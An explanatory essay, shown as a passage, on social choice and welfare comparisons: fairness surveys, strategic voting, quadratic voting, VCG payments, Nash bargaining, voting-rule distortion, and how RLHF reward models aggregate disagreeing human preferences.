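In a Finnish survey, Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked people whether they would support taxing high earners to help low earners if some of the money were lost in the transfer. The answers implied a median e below 0.5. When the same people were asked to choose between two distributions of wages, their answers implied a median above 3. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that when a question mentions taxes, the answers may also reflect distrust of government or the belief that people should keep what they earn.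 Either way, it seems unlikely that the respondents had a stable value of e.

People can also agree about fairness and still want different policies. In the 1990s, East Germans wanted more redistribution than West Germans, but they believed wages were more unequal. When asked what wages should be, the two groups favoured about the same amount of inequality.

### Luck and merit in 60 countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the work in September 2026. Each participant decided whether to redistribute a $6 bonus between two real workers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the options and average results:

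| Who first gets the bonus | Possible final payments | Average inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 each | 0.366 |
| More productive worker | The same | 0.678 |
| Winner of a lottery, with half of any transfer lost | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each | 0.417 |

Inequality here is the difference between what the two workers get, divided by their total, so it is 1 if one worker gets everything. The source of the inequality mattered far more to people than the cost of reducing it.

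*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) explains how the researchers divide each population into three types. Suppose 70% of people accept some inequality when it reflects productivity, and 30% accept it when it reflects luck. Then 30% are egalitarians, who always equalise; 30% are libertarians, who accept both kinds of inequality; and the remaining 40% are meritocrats, who accept inequality only when it reflects productivity. Each person faces only one of the two situations, so the method has to assume that everyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from productivity.

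The meritocratic view is most common in the West, but many countries have large numbers of libertarians and egalitarians. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. In an earlier comparison, the United States had more libertarians and fewer egalitarians than Norway, but about the same share of meritocrats.

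People who accept inequality based on merit may be rewarding victory more than effort or output. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026) describes experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, who widely accepted extreme inequality even when the winner had done only slightly better than the runner-up.

These results are hard to reconcile with welfarism, because the workers end up with the same amounts of money whether the bonus came from luck or productivity. They are much weaker evidence about the utilitarian sum or maximin. Six dollars will hardly change how much another dollar is worth to someone, so a utilitarian has almost no reason to redistribute the bonus, even when redistribution loses no money. Someone who follows maximin would need to know which worker has the worse life, and the participants had no way to tell.

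### Reading values from existing taxes

Economists can avoid surveys by assuming that the tax system is already the best one according to some set of welfare weights, and then calculating the weights. Suppose that if the government takes another £1 from a high earner, it gains only 60p, because high earners respond by earning less. If it takes £1 from a low earner, it gains 90p. A government that is content with its taxes must think that the last pound it raises does equal harm in both cases:

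weight on high earners / 0.6 = weight on low earners / 0.9.

So a pound counts 1.5 times as much for a low earner as for a high earner. Like Pareto's weights, this figure combines how much a pound adds to someone's welfare with how much the government cares about them.

The method has a considerable advantage over dividing $6 because it uses real decisions with high stakes, but it doesn't show that the public endorses the weights. Suppose high earners lobby for tax cuts until taking another £1 from them would raise 95p. Their implied weight is now higher than low earners', although no voter has changed their mind about fairness. A government that overestimates how much people respond to taxes will also seem to have different values from its real ones. Schokkaert and Tarroux therefore describe these studies as attempts to find the value judgements of decision makers.

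Judging current taxes by weights that economists derived from them would also be circular, since the taxes would always pass the test. Weinzierl adds that if the weights can take any values, they may explain nothing. He prefers to start from principles that people can state and defend.

### Are the leading principles too unpopular to use?

The argument from endorsement assumes that the best principle may have too little support. If support means being people's first choice, the American evidence makes this quite plausible for both the utilitarian sum and maximin. But equal sacrifice did not come close to a majority either. Hardly any single principle seems to satisfy most people, so the problem is not simply that theorists have unusual tastes.

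But a principle can be usable without being anyone's favourite. The utilitarian system had 42% support against equal sacrifice, and 63% of people in the later survey accepted the reasoning behind it. If we order the seven tax systems from most to least redistributive, the median person's first choice is one of the mixtures. About two thirds of respondents ranked the five central systems in a way that fits this ordering. If everyone did, a mixture would beat both the pure utilitarian system and equal sacrifice in a majority vote. That mixture would be a natural candidate for a utilitarian's second-best principle.

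These findings don't show who would comply with the principles. The participants were mostly dividing imaginary money or other people's bonuses, so being fair cost them nothing. Schokkaert and Tarroux think this is the right way to study people's norms, because it keeps self-interest out, but they warn against using the answers to predict behaviour. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real world fairness*, point out that fairness concerns can change what happens in markets, politics and organisations even if only some people have them. For example, workers may put in less effort after a pay cut they consider unfair. A tax system that 60% of people call fair could therefore still fail if the other 40% include many of the people whose work generates the revenue.

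## How can voting and bargaining take account of how much people care?

The people in those surveys had little to gain by lying, but members of a group can gain by lying when the group asks how much they care and then acts on the answers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal agree to add up the welfare that each reports. Honest reports give X 17, Z 16 and Y 15. But if Cal claims that Y is worth 8 instead of 5, Y wins with 18, and Cal ends up with a welfare of 5 instead of 1. Ann can respond by claiming that X is worth 12, Cal can raise Y to 11, and neither has a reason to stop.

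The group could ask only for rankings, which nobody can inflate, but people can misreport those too. Suppose each person votes for one option, and ties go to the option first in the alphabet. If they all vote for their favourites, X, Y and Z get one vote each and X wins. If Cal votes for Z instead of Y, Z wins by two votes to one, and Cal is better off than with X.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

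A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by voting insincerely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that any strategy-proof procedure that picks a single winner from at least three options is dictatorial, meaning that one voter's favourite always wins (as stated in Lehtinen 2015, *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*).

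The theorem does not cover every case:

- With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.
- The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences at all. Suppose three people are choosing a tax rate, their favourite rates are 20%, 30% and 45%, and each prefers rates closer to their own favourite. If the group adopts the middle report, the third person gains nothing by claiming to want 90%, because the middle report is still 30%.
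- A group can draw one ballot at random and adopt that person's favourite. Nobody then has a reason to lie, but a mild preference counts as much as a desperate one.

The original theorem is about rankings, but Gibbard also proved a version for other kinds of ballot, including those with scores. If a voting system has three or more possible results, no dictator and no element of chance, the best way to vote must sometimes depend on how other people vote. Neither theorem shows how often people would gain from voting strategically, or whether doing so causes any harm.

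### Score voting

In score voting, everyone gives each option a score from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. The upper limit stops Ann and Cal from reporting ever higher numbers, but they can still exaggerate. If Cal gives Y 10 and the other options 0, while Ann and Ben report their true welfare, Y wins with 20 to X's 16 and Z's 14. If all three give their favorite option 10 and the others 0, every option gets 10, and the result is the same tie as if each person had voted for one option.

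In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight voting rules. He found that score voting was among the most vulnerable to strategy, along with the Borda count and approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like. The Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, was the least vulnerable.

Even honest voters need to know what the scores mean. If a 10 stands for the same level of welfare for everyone, X wins. If everyone gives 10 to their own best option and 0 to their worst, score voting becomes relative utilitarianism, and Z wins. Lehtinen denies that voting rules contain comparisons of welfare, because votes need not match what people feel. He is right that we can't infer people's welfare from their ballots, but score voting still needs instructions, and when voters follow them honestly,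 the instructions determine how welfare is compared.

### Paying for the cost to others

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a method that gives people a reason to report honestly how much they care. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them in money, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss that their report causes everyone else. This is the highest total the others could have had if that person had not taken part, minus the total they actually get.

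Suppose each point of welfare is worth £1 to Ann, Ben and Cal. X wins with £17, and the payments are:

| Person | Others' total in X | Others' total in Y | Others' total in Z | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £7 | £10 | £9 | £10 − £7 = £3 |
| Ben | £11 | £10 | £9 | £0 |
| Cal | £16 | £10 | £14 | £0 |

If Cal now claims that Y is worth £8, Y wins by £18 to £17. Without Cal, the others would have had £16 from X, but they get only £10 from Y, so Cal must pay £6. Moving from X to Y is worth only £4 to Cal, so the lie makes Cal worse off.

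This works in general because of how the payment is built. After paying, Ann has

what the chosen option is worth to her + what the others say it is worth to them − the best total they could have had without her.

She can't affect the last term, so she wants the group to choose the option with the highest sum of the first two. The group does that if she tells the truth.

Ann's £3 has to leave the group, because if Ben and Cal expected to share it, they would have a reason to change their reports so that she pays more. The three therefore end up with £17 − £3 = £14 between them, although Y would have given them £15 with no payments. Economists have proved that no scheme of this kind can always choose the highest total, keep everyone honest and have payments that add up to zero.

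People can also collude. If Ben claims that X is worth £9 to him instead of £6, the total value that everyone except Ann places on X rises to £10, and Ann pays nothing. This costs Ben nothing, so Ann could easily reward him.

Budgets matter too. If Cal has only £2 and the group can't collect more, Cal can exaggerate, pay £2 and gain £4.

Differences in wealth are a more serious problem because they affect the result even when everybody is honest. Suppose Cal's welfare is really 2 in X, 10 in Y and 4 in Z, so Y has the highest total. But Cal is poor, so a pound adds two points to Cal's welfare. Cal then truthfully reports £1, £5 and £2, and X wins as before. The payments lead people to report honestly what they would pay, not how much their welfare would change.

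### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes, and v votes cost £v² in total. The first vote costs £1, the second £3, the third £5 and the fourth £7.

Suppose a reform would give Ann and Ben £20 each and cost Cal £80, and each of them thinks that one more vote has a 10% chance of changing the result. A vote is then worth £2 each to Ann and Ben, and £8 to Cal. Ann and Ben buy one vote each, because a second would cost more than it is worth to them. Cal buys four, and the reform fails by four votes to two. It would have passed under majority rule, although it does twice as much harm as good.

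People buy votes in proportion to their stakes because the cost of an extra vote rises in proportion to the number of votes they already have. If people can buy fractions of a vote, someone with v votes pays for more at a rate of 2v per vote. Someone who gains G from winning, and whose vote has a probability p of deciding the result, therefore buys votes until 2v = pG, which gives v = pG/2. If p is the same for everyone, a person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes. If every vote cost £5 instead, Ann and Ben would buy none, and Cal would buy as many as possible.

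Voters don't all have exactly the same p. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl show that in their model, two randomly chosen voters almost certainly have nearly the same p once the electorate is large enough. Quadratic voting then comes close to maximising total value, but that value is measured in money, so the problem of wealth remains.

In *Voting Squared* (2015), Eric Posner and Weyl propose quadratic voting for politics as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority. Its supporters often avoid the problem of wealth by giving everyone the same number of tokens, which have no use outside the vote. Colorado's House Democrats tried this in 2019 to decide which bills to fund. Previously, each lawmaker had picked 10 or 15 bills, which produced a "big blob" of bills with similar support, according to The Colorado Sun. This time, each of the 41 lawmakers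 had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. That was enough for 10 votes on one bill or 5 votes on each of four, as Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) explains. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that nobody spent everything on one bill, and that a bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin.

The tokens gave the lawmakers the clearer list of priorities they wanted. But a lawmaker who cares intensely about all 107 bills gets the same 100 tokens as one who hardly cares about any. Tokens therefore show which bills matter most to each lawmaker, but not whether a bill matters more to one lawmaker than to another. Equal budgets are a convention for comparing people, like giving everyone's utilities the same range.

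*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) tested quadratic voting with two samples of Californians and four proposals prepared for the 2016 ballot. It also tested storable votes, which let people save extra votes for the proposals they care about most. In a version of the study called *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez resampled the answers to simulate two sets of 10,000 elections. Both systems let some minorities win and raised average welfare compared with majority voting. Quadratic voting raised it more, but it also more often let minorities win when they had less at stake than the majority.

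### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of gains, measuring each person's gain from what they would have if the talks failed. If all three people would have 0 without a deal, the products are the same as earlier (60 for X, 125 for Y and 98 for Z), so they choose Y, whatever unit we use for Cal. Adding 10 to all of Cal's numbers doesn't change the choice either, because it also raises Cal's fallback by 10, leaving Cal's gains the same.

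Nash showed that the product follows from four conditions. No other option may be better for everyone, people in identical positions must gain equally, units must not matter, and removing options that nobody chose must not change the choice. For two people who can also agree on lotteries, the argument goes as follows:

1. Find the possible pair of gains with the largest product, and change the units so that this pair is (1, 1).
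2. No possible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of it and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a larger product than (1, 1).
3. Imagine that every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were possible. The two people would be in identical positions, so they would have to gain equally, and (1, 1) is the best equal pair.
4. Now remove the imaginary pairs. Nobody chose them, so the choice is still (1, 1).

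*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out that no social preference satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which Harsanyi assumed, could produce Nash's choices. If there is one dose of medicine, giving it outright to either Ann or Ben has a Nash product of 1 × 0 = 0, but tossing a coin for it has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Diamond also thought society should prefer the coin toss.

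The result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose Ben and Cal would still have 0 if the talks failed, but Ann would have something to live on:

| Ann's fallback | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 125 | 98 | Y |
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 42 | Z |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 28 | X |

As Ann's fallback improves, the group moves from her worst option to her best, although X, Y and Z haven't changed. This may predict well what hard bargainers would agree to, but it is much less attractive as a principle of fairness, because it favours people who have better fallbacks. A society that wants to use the product therefore has to decide which fallback is fair, and that may be as controversial as choosing an exchange rate between people.

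Bargainers can also lie. If Ann's fallback is 4, Z wins when everyone is honest. Cal would gain nothing by doubling every number, but could get Y by claiming that X and Z are barely better than no agreement, at 0.5 each. The scores would then be 18 for X, 25 for Y and 10.5 for Z. Ann has a reason to overstate her fallback.

### How much welfare can a ranking lose?

If people exaggerate whenever we ask how much they care, we might ask them only to rank the options and try to limit the welfare lost as a result. Computer scientists measure this loss by a voting rule's distortion, which is the highest total welfare that any option would give, divided by the total from the option the rule picks, in the worst case that fits the rankings. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best total.

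*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the voters prefer a, half prefer b, and the rule picks a. If a's supporters hardly care which option wins and value each at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0, then average welfare is 1/4 under a and 3/4 under b, so the distortion is 3. Tossing a coin would give an average of 1/2 and reduce the distortion to 1.5. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) studies the rule that always chooses the lottery with the lowest distortion for the rankings voters submit.

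Here each voter's values add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that without a restriction like this, rankings provide little information about total welfare, because a few voters might care enormously while the rest don't care at all. So the calculation still needs a convention for comparing people.

With this convention, plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, has a distortion of at most m², where m is the number of options. If there are n voters, the winner is the favourite of at least n/m of them. Each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, because each voter's values add up to 1. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², and no option's total can exceed n. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule can do fundamentally better without using chance. The guarantee is still weak, since with ten options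 it allows the best option's total to be 100 times the winner's.

The Borda count doesn't guarantee any share of the achievable welfare. Suppose half the voters rank four options a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. Option b wins with an average of 2 points, against 1.5 for a and d. If everyone cares only about getting their first choice, b gives nobody any welfare, while a or d would satisfy half the voters.

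This seems a poor reason to prefer plurality voting, since such extreme cases may be rare. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites results showing that Borda does very well in average cases, including a proof that it gives the highest expected total utility among rules that award points by rank.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, explain part of the difference by assuming that voters sometimes rank two options the wrong way round, and are more likely to do so the less they care about the choice. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer *a*, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 40 people strongly prefer *b*, by 1. With a moderate amount of noise (β = 5 in their formula), someone in the first group ranks *a* higher 62% of the time, and someone in the second ranks *b* higher 99% of the time. The first group's votes mostly cancel out, leaving an average lead of about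 15 votes for *a*, while the second group produces a lead of about 39 for *b*, so *b* wins comfortably.

Alipour and Goyal prove that in this model the distortion of the Borda count has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of options. The limit is about 5 when β = 5. Plurality voting can do much worse. But the model assumes that the same difference in welfare makes everyone equally reliable. If Ann is more careful than Cal, her rankings will count for more even when she cares less.

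### Can strategic voting help?

Lehtinen argues that strategic voting, which most theorists treat as a defect, often raises total welfare because people's willingness to abandon their favourite option reveals how much they care.

Suppose 100 people vote for one of three candidates. Forty value A at 1 and the others at 0, and 35 value B at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 25 value C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with a total welfare of 40, although B's total is 35 + 25 × 0.9 = 57.5. Suppose C's supporters think a tie between A and B is five times as likely as a tie between A and C. If we ignore ties between B and C, a vote for B is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 to them and a vote for C is worth 1, so they switch to B, and B wins. If they valued B at only 0.1, a vote for B would be worth 0.5, so they would stay with C. A would then win, which would be the better result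 because B's total would be only 37.5.

In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), Lehtinen simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates. Under plurality voting, the candidate with the highest total utility won significantly more often when people voted strategically. Approval voting did well whether or not they did. In one set of approval elections, about 87% of the people whose second choice was the most broadly liked candidate also voted for that candidate, compared with 12% of those whose second choice was the least liked candidate.

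Lehtinen admits that this fails when beliefs alone drive people's votes. If C's supporters are certain that C can't win, they will switch to B even if they value B at only 0.1, and B will win despite having the lower total. He thinks real people rarely do this. When he assumed that voters switch only to candidates they value at 0.2 or more, the results improved.

In Kavner and Xia's *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, people change their votes one at a time until nobody wants to change again. This raises welfare on average, but the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. With 300 voters who value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the loss can be at least 49 points out of a possible 300. The average gain comes from a contest between the two leading candidates, in which the one that most people prefer wins. It can't come from some people caring more than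 others, as it does in Lehtinen's argument, because everybody's values follow the same pattern in this model.

Lehtinen holds that no voter's utility should count more than twice as much as another's, since otherwise we would wonder why everyone has one vote. That makes sense as a principle of political equality, but it doesn't show that nobody has ten times as much at stake as someone else. Someone with that much at stake can abandon their favourite, but they still have only one vote.

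### Honesty, information and acceptance

| Design | Is honesty the best policy? | What people must report | Likely objection from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Not always | An order of preference | Strong feelings count no more than weak ones |
| Score voting | Often not | A score for each option | People who exaggerate gain influence |
| Payments for the cost to others | Yes, if people act alone and can pay | A money value for each option | The rich have more influence, and the money must leave the group |
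| Quadratic voting | Roughly, in large groups | How many votes to buy on each issue | It is complicated, and unfair if people pay with money |
| Nash product | Not always | Gains compared with a fallback | People with a good fallback do better |

The payment scheme is the best at getting people to report honestly how much they care, but it is probably the least acceptable to the public, since many people will see it as charging for political influence. Tokens avoid this objection, but they don't show how much a person has at stake overall.

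People seem willing to use ballots that show how much they care. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) compared cumulative voting, in which people spread a fixed number of points over projects for a public budget, with ranking the projects. It found that 75% of participants preferred cumulative voting and 19% preferred ranking. Participants also rated cumulative voting higher for letting them express their preferences (7.63 out of 10, compared with 6.06 for ranking). But people who like a ballot may not accept the result when they lose to a passionate minority, and that acceptance matters more for endorsement.

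Goodland reports in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that a Denver judge ruled Colorado's system illegal in January 2024, and that Democrats replaced it. The problem was the secrecy of the ballots, not the number of tokens each vote required. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* calls this a crucial lesson in transparency for public bodies. Publishing the ballots would let voters hold their representatives to account, but it would also give lawmakers a new reason to misreport their priorities, because they could spend tokens on whatever looks good to voters.

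## How do AI systems combine people's preferences, and would their own welfare count?

Companies that build AI chatbots show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use a very large number of these judgements to train the chatbot to give more responses like the preferred ones. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When people disagree about which response is better, the training has to combine their judgements, much as an election combines votes, and developers don't always notice that they have chosen a way of doing it.

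### Many judgements, one score

RLHF has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every response y a score r(y). They choose the scores so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) predicts as well as possible how often people prefer y to z, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer y.
3. They train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

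The formula in step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has one true score and that anyone who disagrees with the scores has made a random mistake. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the scores as the utilities of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's comparisons.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the disagreement is real, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, given enough data and no restrictions on the scores. A response scores highly if a random person is likely to prefer it to a random alternative from the training data.

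Suppose X, Y and Z are three chatbot responses, and the welfare numbers for Ann, Ben and Cal are the same as at the start. Two of the three people prefer Z to X, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Y. The best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for Z, 0 for X and −0.47 for Y. So Z comes first, although X gives the largest total welfare and Y is best for the worst-off person.

Step 3 can then turn a modest lead into near-certainty. If the chatbot gave each response a third of the time before training, its probabilities afterwards are proportional to eᵏʳ, where k measures how hard developers push towards high scores. When k is 1, the chatbot gives Z 50% of the time, X 31% and Y 19%. When k is 10, it gives Z 99% of the time.

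The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. That might be what we want from a chatbot that serves millions of people, but critics complain that it rewards blandness. It also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which matters more for chatbots than for elections because a chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose 60% of people prefer response P to Q, 55% prefer P to R, and 70% prefer Q to R. P ranks above Q because it wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average, while Q wins 55%. If the training data also include a paraphrase of R, P's average falls to 56.7% and Q's rises to 60%, so Q overtakes P. One remedy is to give less weight to near-duplicates, but somebody then has to decide how similar two responses must be to qualify.

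Real reward models can't give every response its own score, because they have to score responses that nobody has compared. This can cause a worse failure, in which a model scores one response above another that everybody prefers. For example, if people usually prefer longer responses, a reward model that could detect only length would score the longer of two responses higher even where everybody prefers the shorter one. Real reward models detect far more than length, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that models which add up a fixed list of features can fail in the same way. The result may then be worse than that of any standard voting rule, since all of those rules respect unanimous preferences.

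### What one comparison per person leaves out

Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but leximin and the Nash product both rank the first response higher. To apply either rule, developers need to know how welfare varies between people, but they often keep only a single anonymous comparison from each person.

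Asking each person to compare one pair of responses isn't enough to show how many people a response would make unhappy. In one town, half the people want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another town, half want formal responses, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. If people who don't care pick at random, every pair of responses splits both towns evenly. But a long response makes half the people in the first town unhappy and nobody in the second.

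Now suppose we ask each person two questions:

- Do you prefer a long, formal response or a short, informal one?
- Do you prefer a long, informal response or a short, formal one?

In the first town, each person chooses either the long response both times or the short response both times. In the second, each person chooses either the formal response both times or the informal response both times. We can therefore tell the towns apart by getting two answers from the same person, but not by getting one answer from each of two people.

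*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general for a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure inequality. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and so to apply any rule based on it. One is enough for this if people also say whether their preference is strong.

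*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that nobody can learn people's average preference from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 70% of people prefer response P by 1 unit and 30% prefer response Q by 3 units. Q has the higher average, but under the Bradley–Terry formula P wins about 53% of comparisons. P would win about the same share if everybody preferred it by 0.1 units, and then P would have the higher average.

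Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody can care three times as much as anybody else. They assume this because rankings don't show scale. The simplification is reasonable, but it is also a convention for comparing people, much like giving everyone's utilities the same range.

They also consider ranking responses by average utility minus α times the standard deviation, which measures how much utility varies between people. This penalises inequality, but it can also penalise Pareto improvements. If α is 1.5 and two people each have a utility of 2, raising one person's utility to 6 lowers the score from 2 to 1.

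*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when people disagree in comparison data, they may have lasting differences, or the format may have forced them to choose when they preferred neither response. A developer who counts both as disagreement will overestimate how divided people are. More detailed questions may also help with this problem. The time people take to answer could indicate how much they care, though a slow answer might only mean that the responses were long.

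### How much welfare can training lose?

Even if comparisons can't identify the best response, we can ask how much welfare a training method might lose. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio computer scientists also use for voting rules. They assume that every response is worth between 0 and 1 to every user, and that a user picks the better of two responses with probability σ(β × difference in value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

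The loss arises because comparisons exaggerate weak preferences. When β is 5, as in Alipour and Goyal's example, a preference of 0.1 moves somebody's choices 12 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of 1 moves them 49 points. So a person with ten times as much at stake has only about four times as much influence. In the limit, a unit of welfare spread thinly over many people has

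(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

times as much influence as a unit that belongs entirely to one person. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this number. For β = 5 it is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without a reward model. It treats the comparison data as a game between two chatbots, won by the one whose response more people prefer, and trains the chatbot towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. If one response beats every other by a majority, the chatbot always gives that response, so it would give Z to Ann, Ben and Cal. If three responses form a cycle with equal majorities, it gives each a third of the time.

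RLHF does worse. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the limit, even if there is no restriction on how much training can change the chatbot. When the penalty in step 3 keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the chatbot gave before training. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has a distortion proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. According to the paper's lay summary, RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. This removes the most alarming result and gives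 developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of their own model's responses. But a guarantee proportional to β is still weak, since at β = 5 even the best method could lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

These results all concern averages, and a chatbot with a high average can still serve some people badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to subgroups of users, and asks whether a chatbot with access to users' settings and history could meet that guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

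Some randomness may also help. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that narrow a list of options for people who sometimes misjudge what they would like. The assistant that maximises total welfare never randomises, but in some cases only one that randomises makes every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone. This is similar to tossing a coin for the medicine in Diamond's example.

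### Decisions that affect other people

A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by giving Ann and Cal different responses, though Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that this will reinforce what people already think. But a system that allocates kidneys can't give every citizen a separate allocation.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to design systems of this kind. The obvious approach is to adjust the system's internal parameters until welfare is as high as possible, but welfare depends on those parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead describe a system by its impact, a list of how much it delivers of each feature that people care about, such as years of life gained. For each decision, they take the difference in features between the two options and multiply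 it by the probability of choosing the first option minus one half. The impact is the average over all decisions. If θₙ lists person n's weights on the features and ψ is the impact, then

welfare of person n = θₙ · ψ,

measured relative to deciding everything by coin toss. Adding up welfare is now a linear problem, and so is adding up welfare subject to a limit on how much anybody may lose.

Suppose a system faces two equally common kinds of decision. The table shows each person's gain if the system chooses the first option over the second.

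| Decision | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Second kind | +3 | −2 | +1 |

A system that maximises the total always chooses the first option. Compared with tossing a coin, Ann gains an average of 2.25 per decision and Ben loses 1. If we require that nobody do worse than under the coin toss, the system should choose the first option in the first kind of decision and the second option in the second kind. Ann then gains 0.75, Ben breaks even, and their combined gain falls from 1.25 to 0.75.

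We would get the same result without the limit by counting Ben's welfare between 1.5 and 3 times as much as Ann's. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, a limit on harm is equivalent to a weighted sum with extra weight on the people it protects. The limit can also protect a group by using the group's average preferences instead of one person's, but individual members may still lose.

They tested several methods on records of real people's choices. One method picks a person at random for each decision and follows that person's preference, so nobody has a reason to lie. The table shows how much of the highest achievable total this method loses.

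| Choices between | Share of total welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% |

In theory, this method can lose almost everything when a few people care enormously and most people slightly prefer the opposite. None of the four datasets looked like that, but 42% is still a lot to lose for the sake of honesty.

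RLHF can have the same average effect as picking a person at random, if the system chooses between options with the probabilities it has learned instead of always choosing the higher-scoring option. Choosing this way also rewards exaggeration. If Ann prefers the first option only slightly, she does better to report a strong preference, for the same reason that people exaggerate in score voting.

In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some people did worse than under a coin toss whether the system followed RLHF, a randomly chosen person's preferences or total utility. Setting a limit on harm protected them but lowered the average, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. A society might reasonably decide that some of them should lose, but the method shows how much protecting them would lower the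 average.

These tests have important limitations. The researchers inferred how much people care from their choices, so somebody who answers consistently may seem to care more than somebody who hesitates. The simple model of preferences predicted 88% of new choices about kidneys but only 60% in trolley problems, so the trolley figures deserve less trust. In the kidney data, "welfare" means how far the allocation matches the respondents' views about who should get a kidney. The patients' own gains and losses, which are presumably the reason for allocating kidneys carefully, enter the total only through those views. Wojtowicz and colleagues also leave open who should set the limits.

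### Sharing a power line

Many automated systems make distributive decisions without any model of human preferences. When the sun is strong, household solar panels can produce more electricity than the local grid can carry, so an automatic controller has to turn some of them down. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, describe three rules for this, each with a different justification:

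- Minimise the total amount of electricity lost. This makes the most of renewable energy, which the law sometimes requires.
- Make the largest loss as small as possible. This treats the grid as a public good to which everyone should have equal access.
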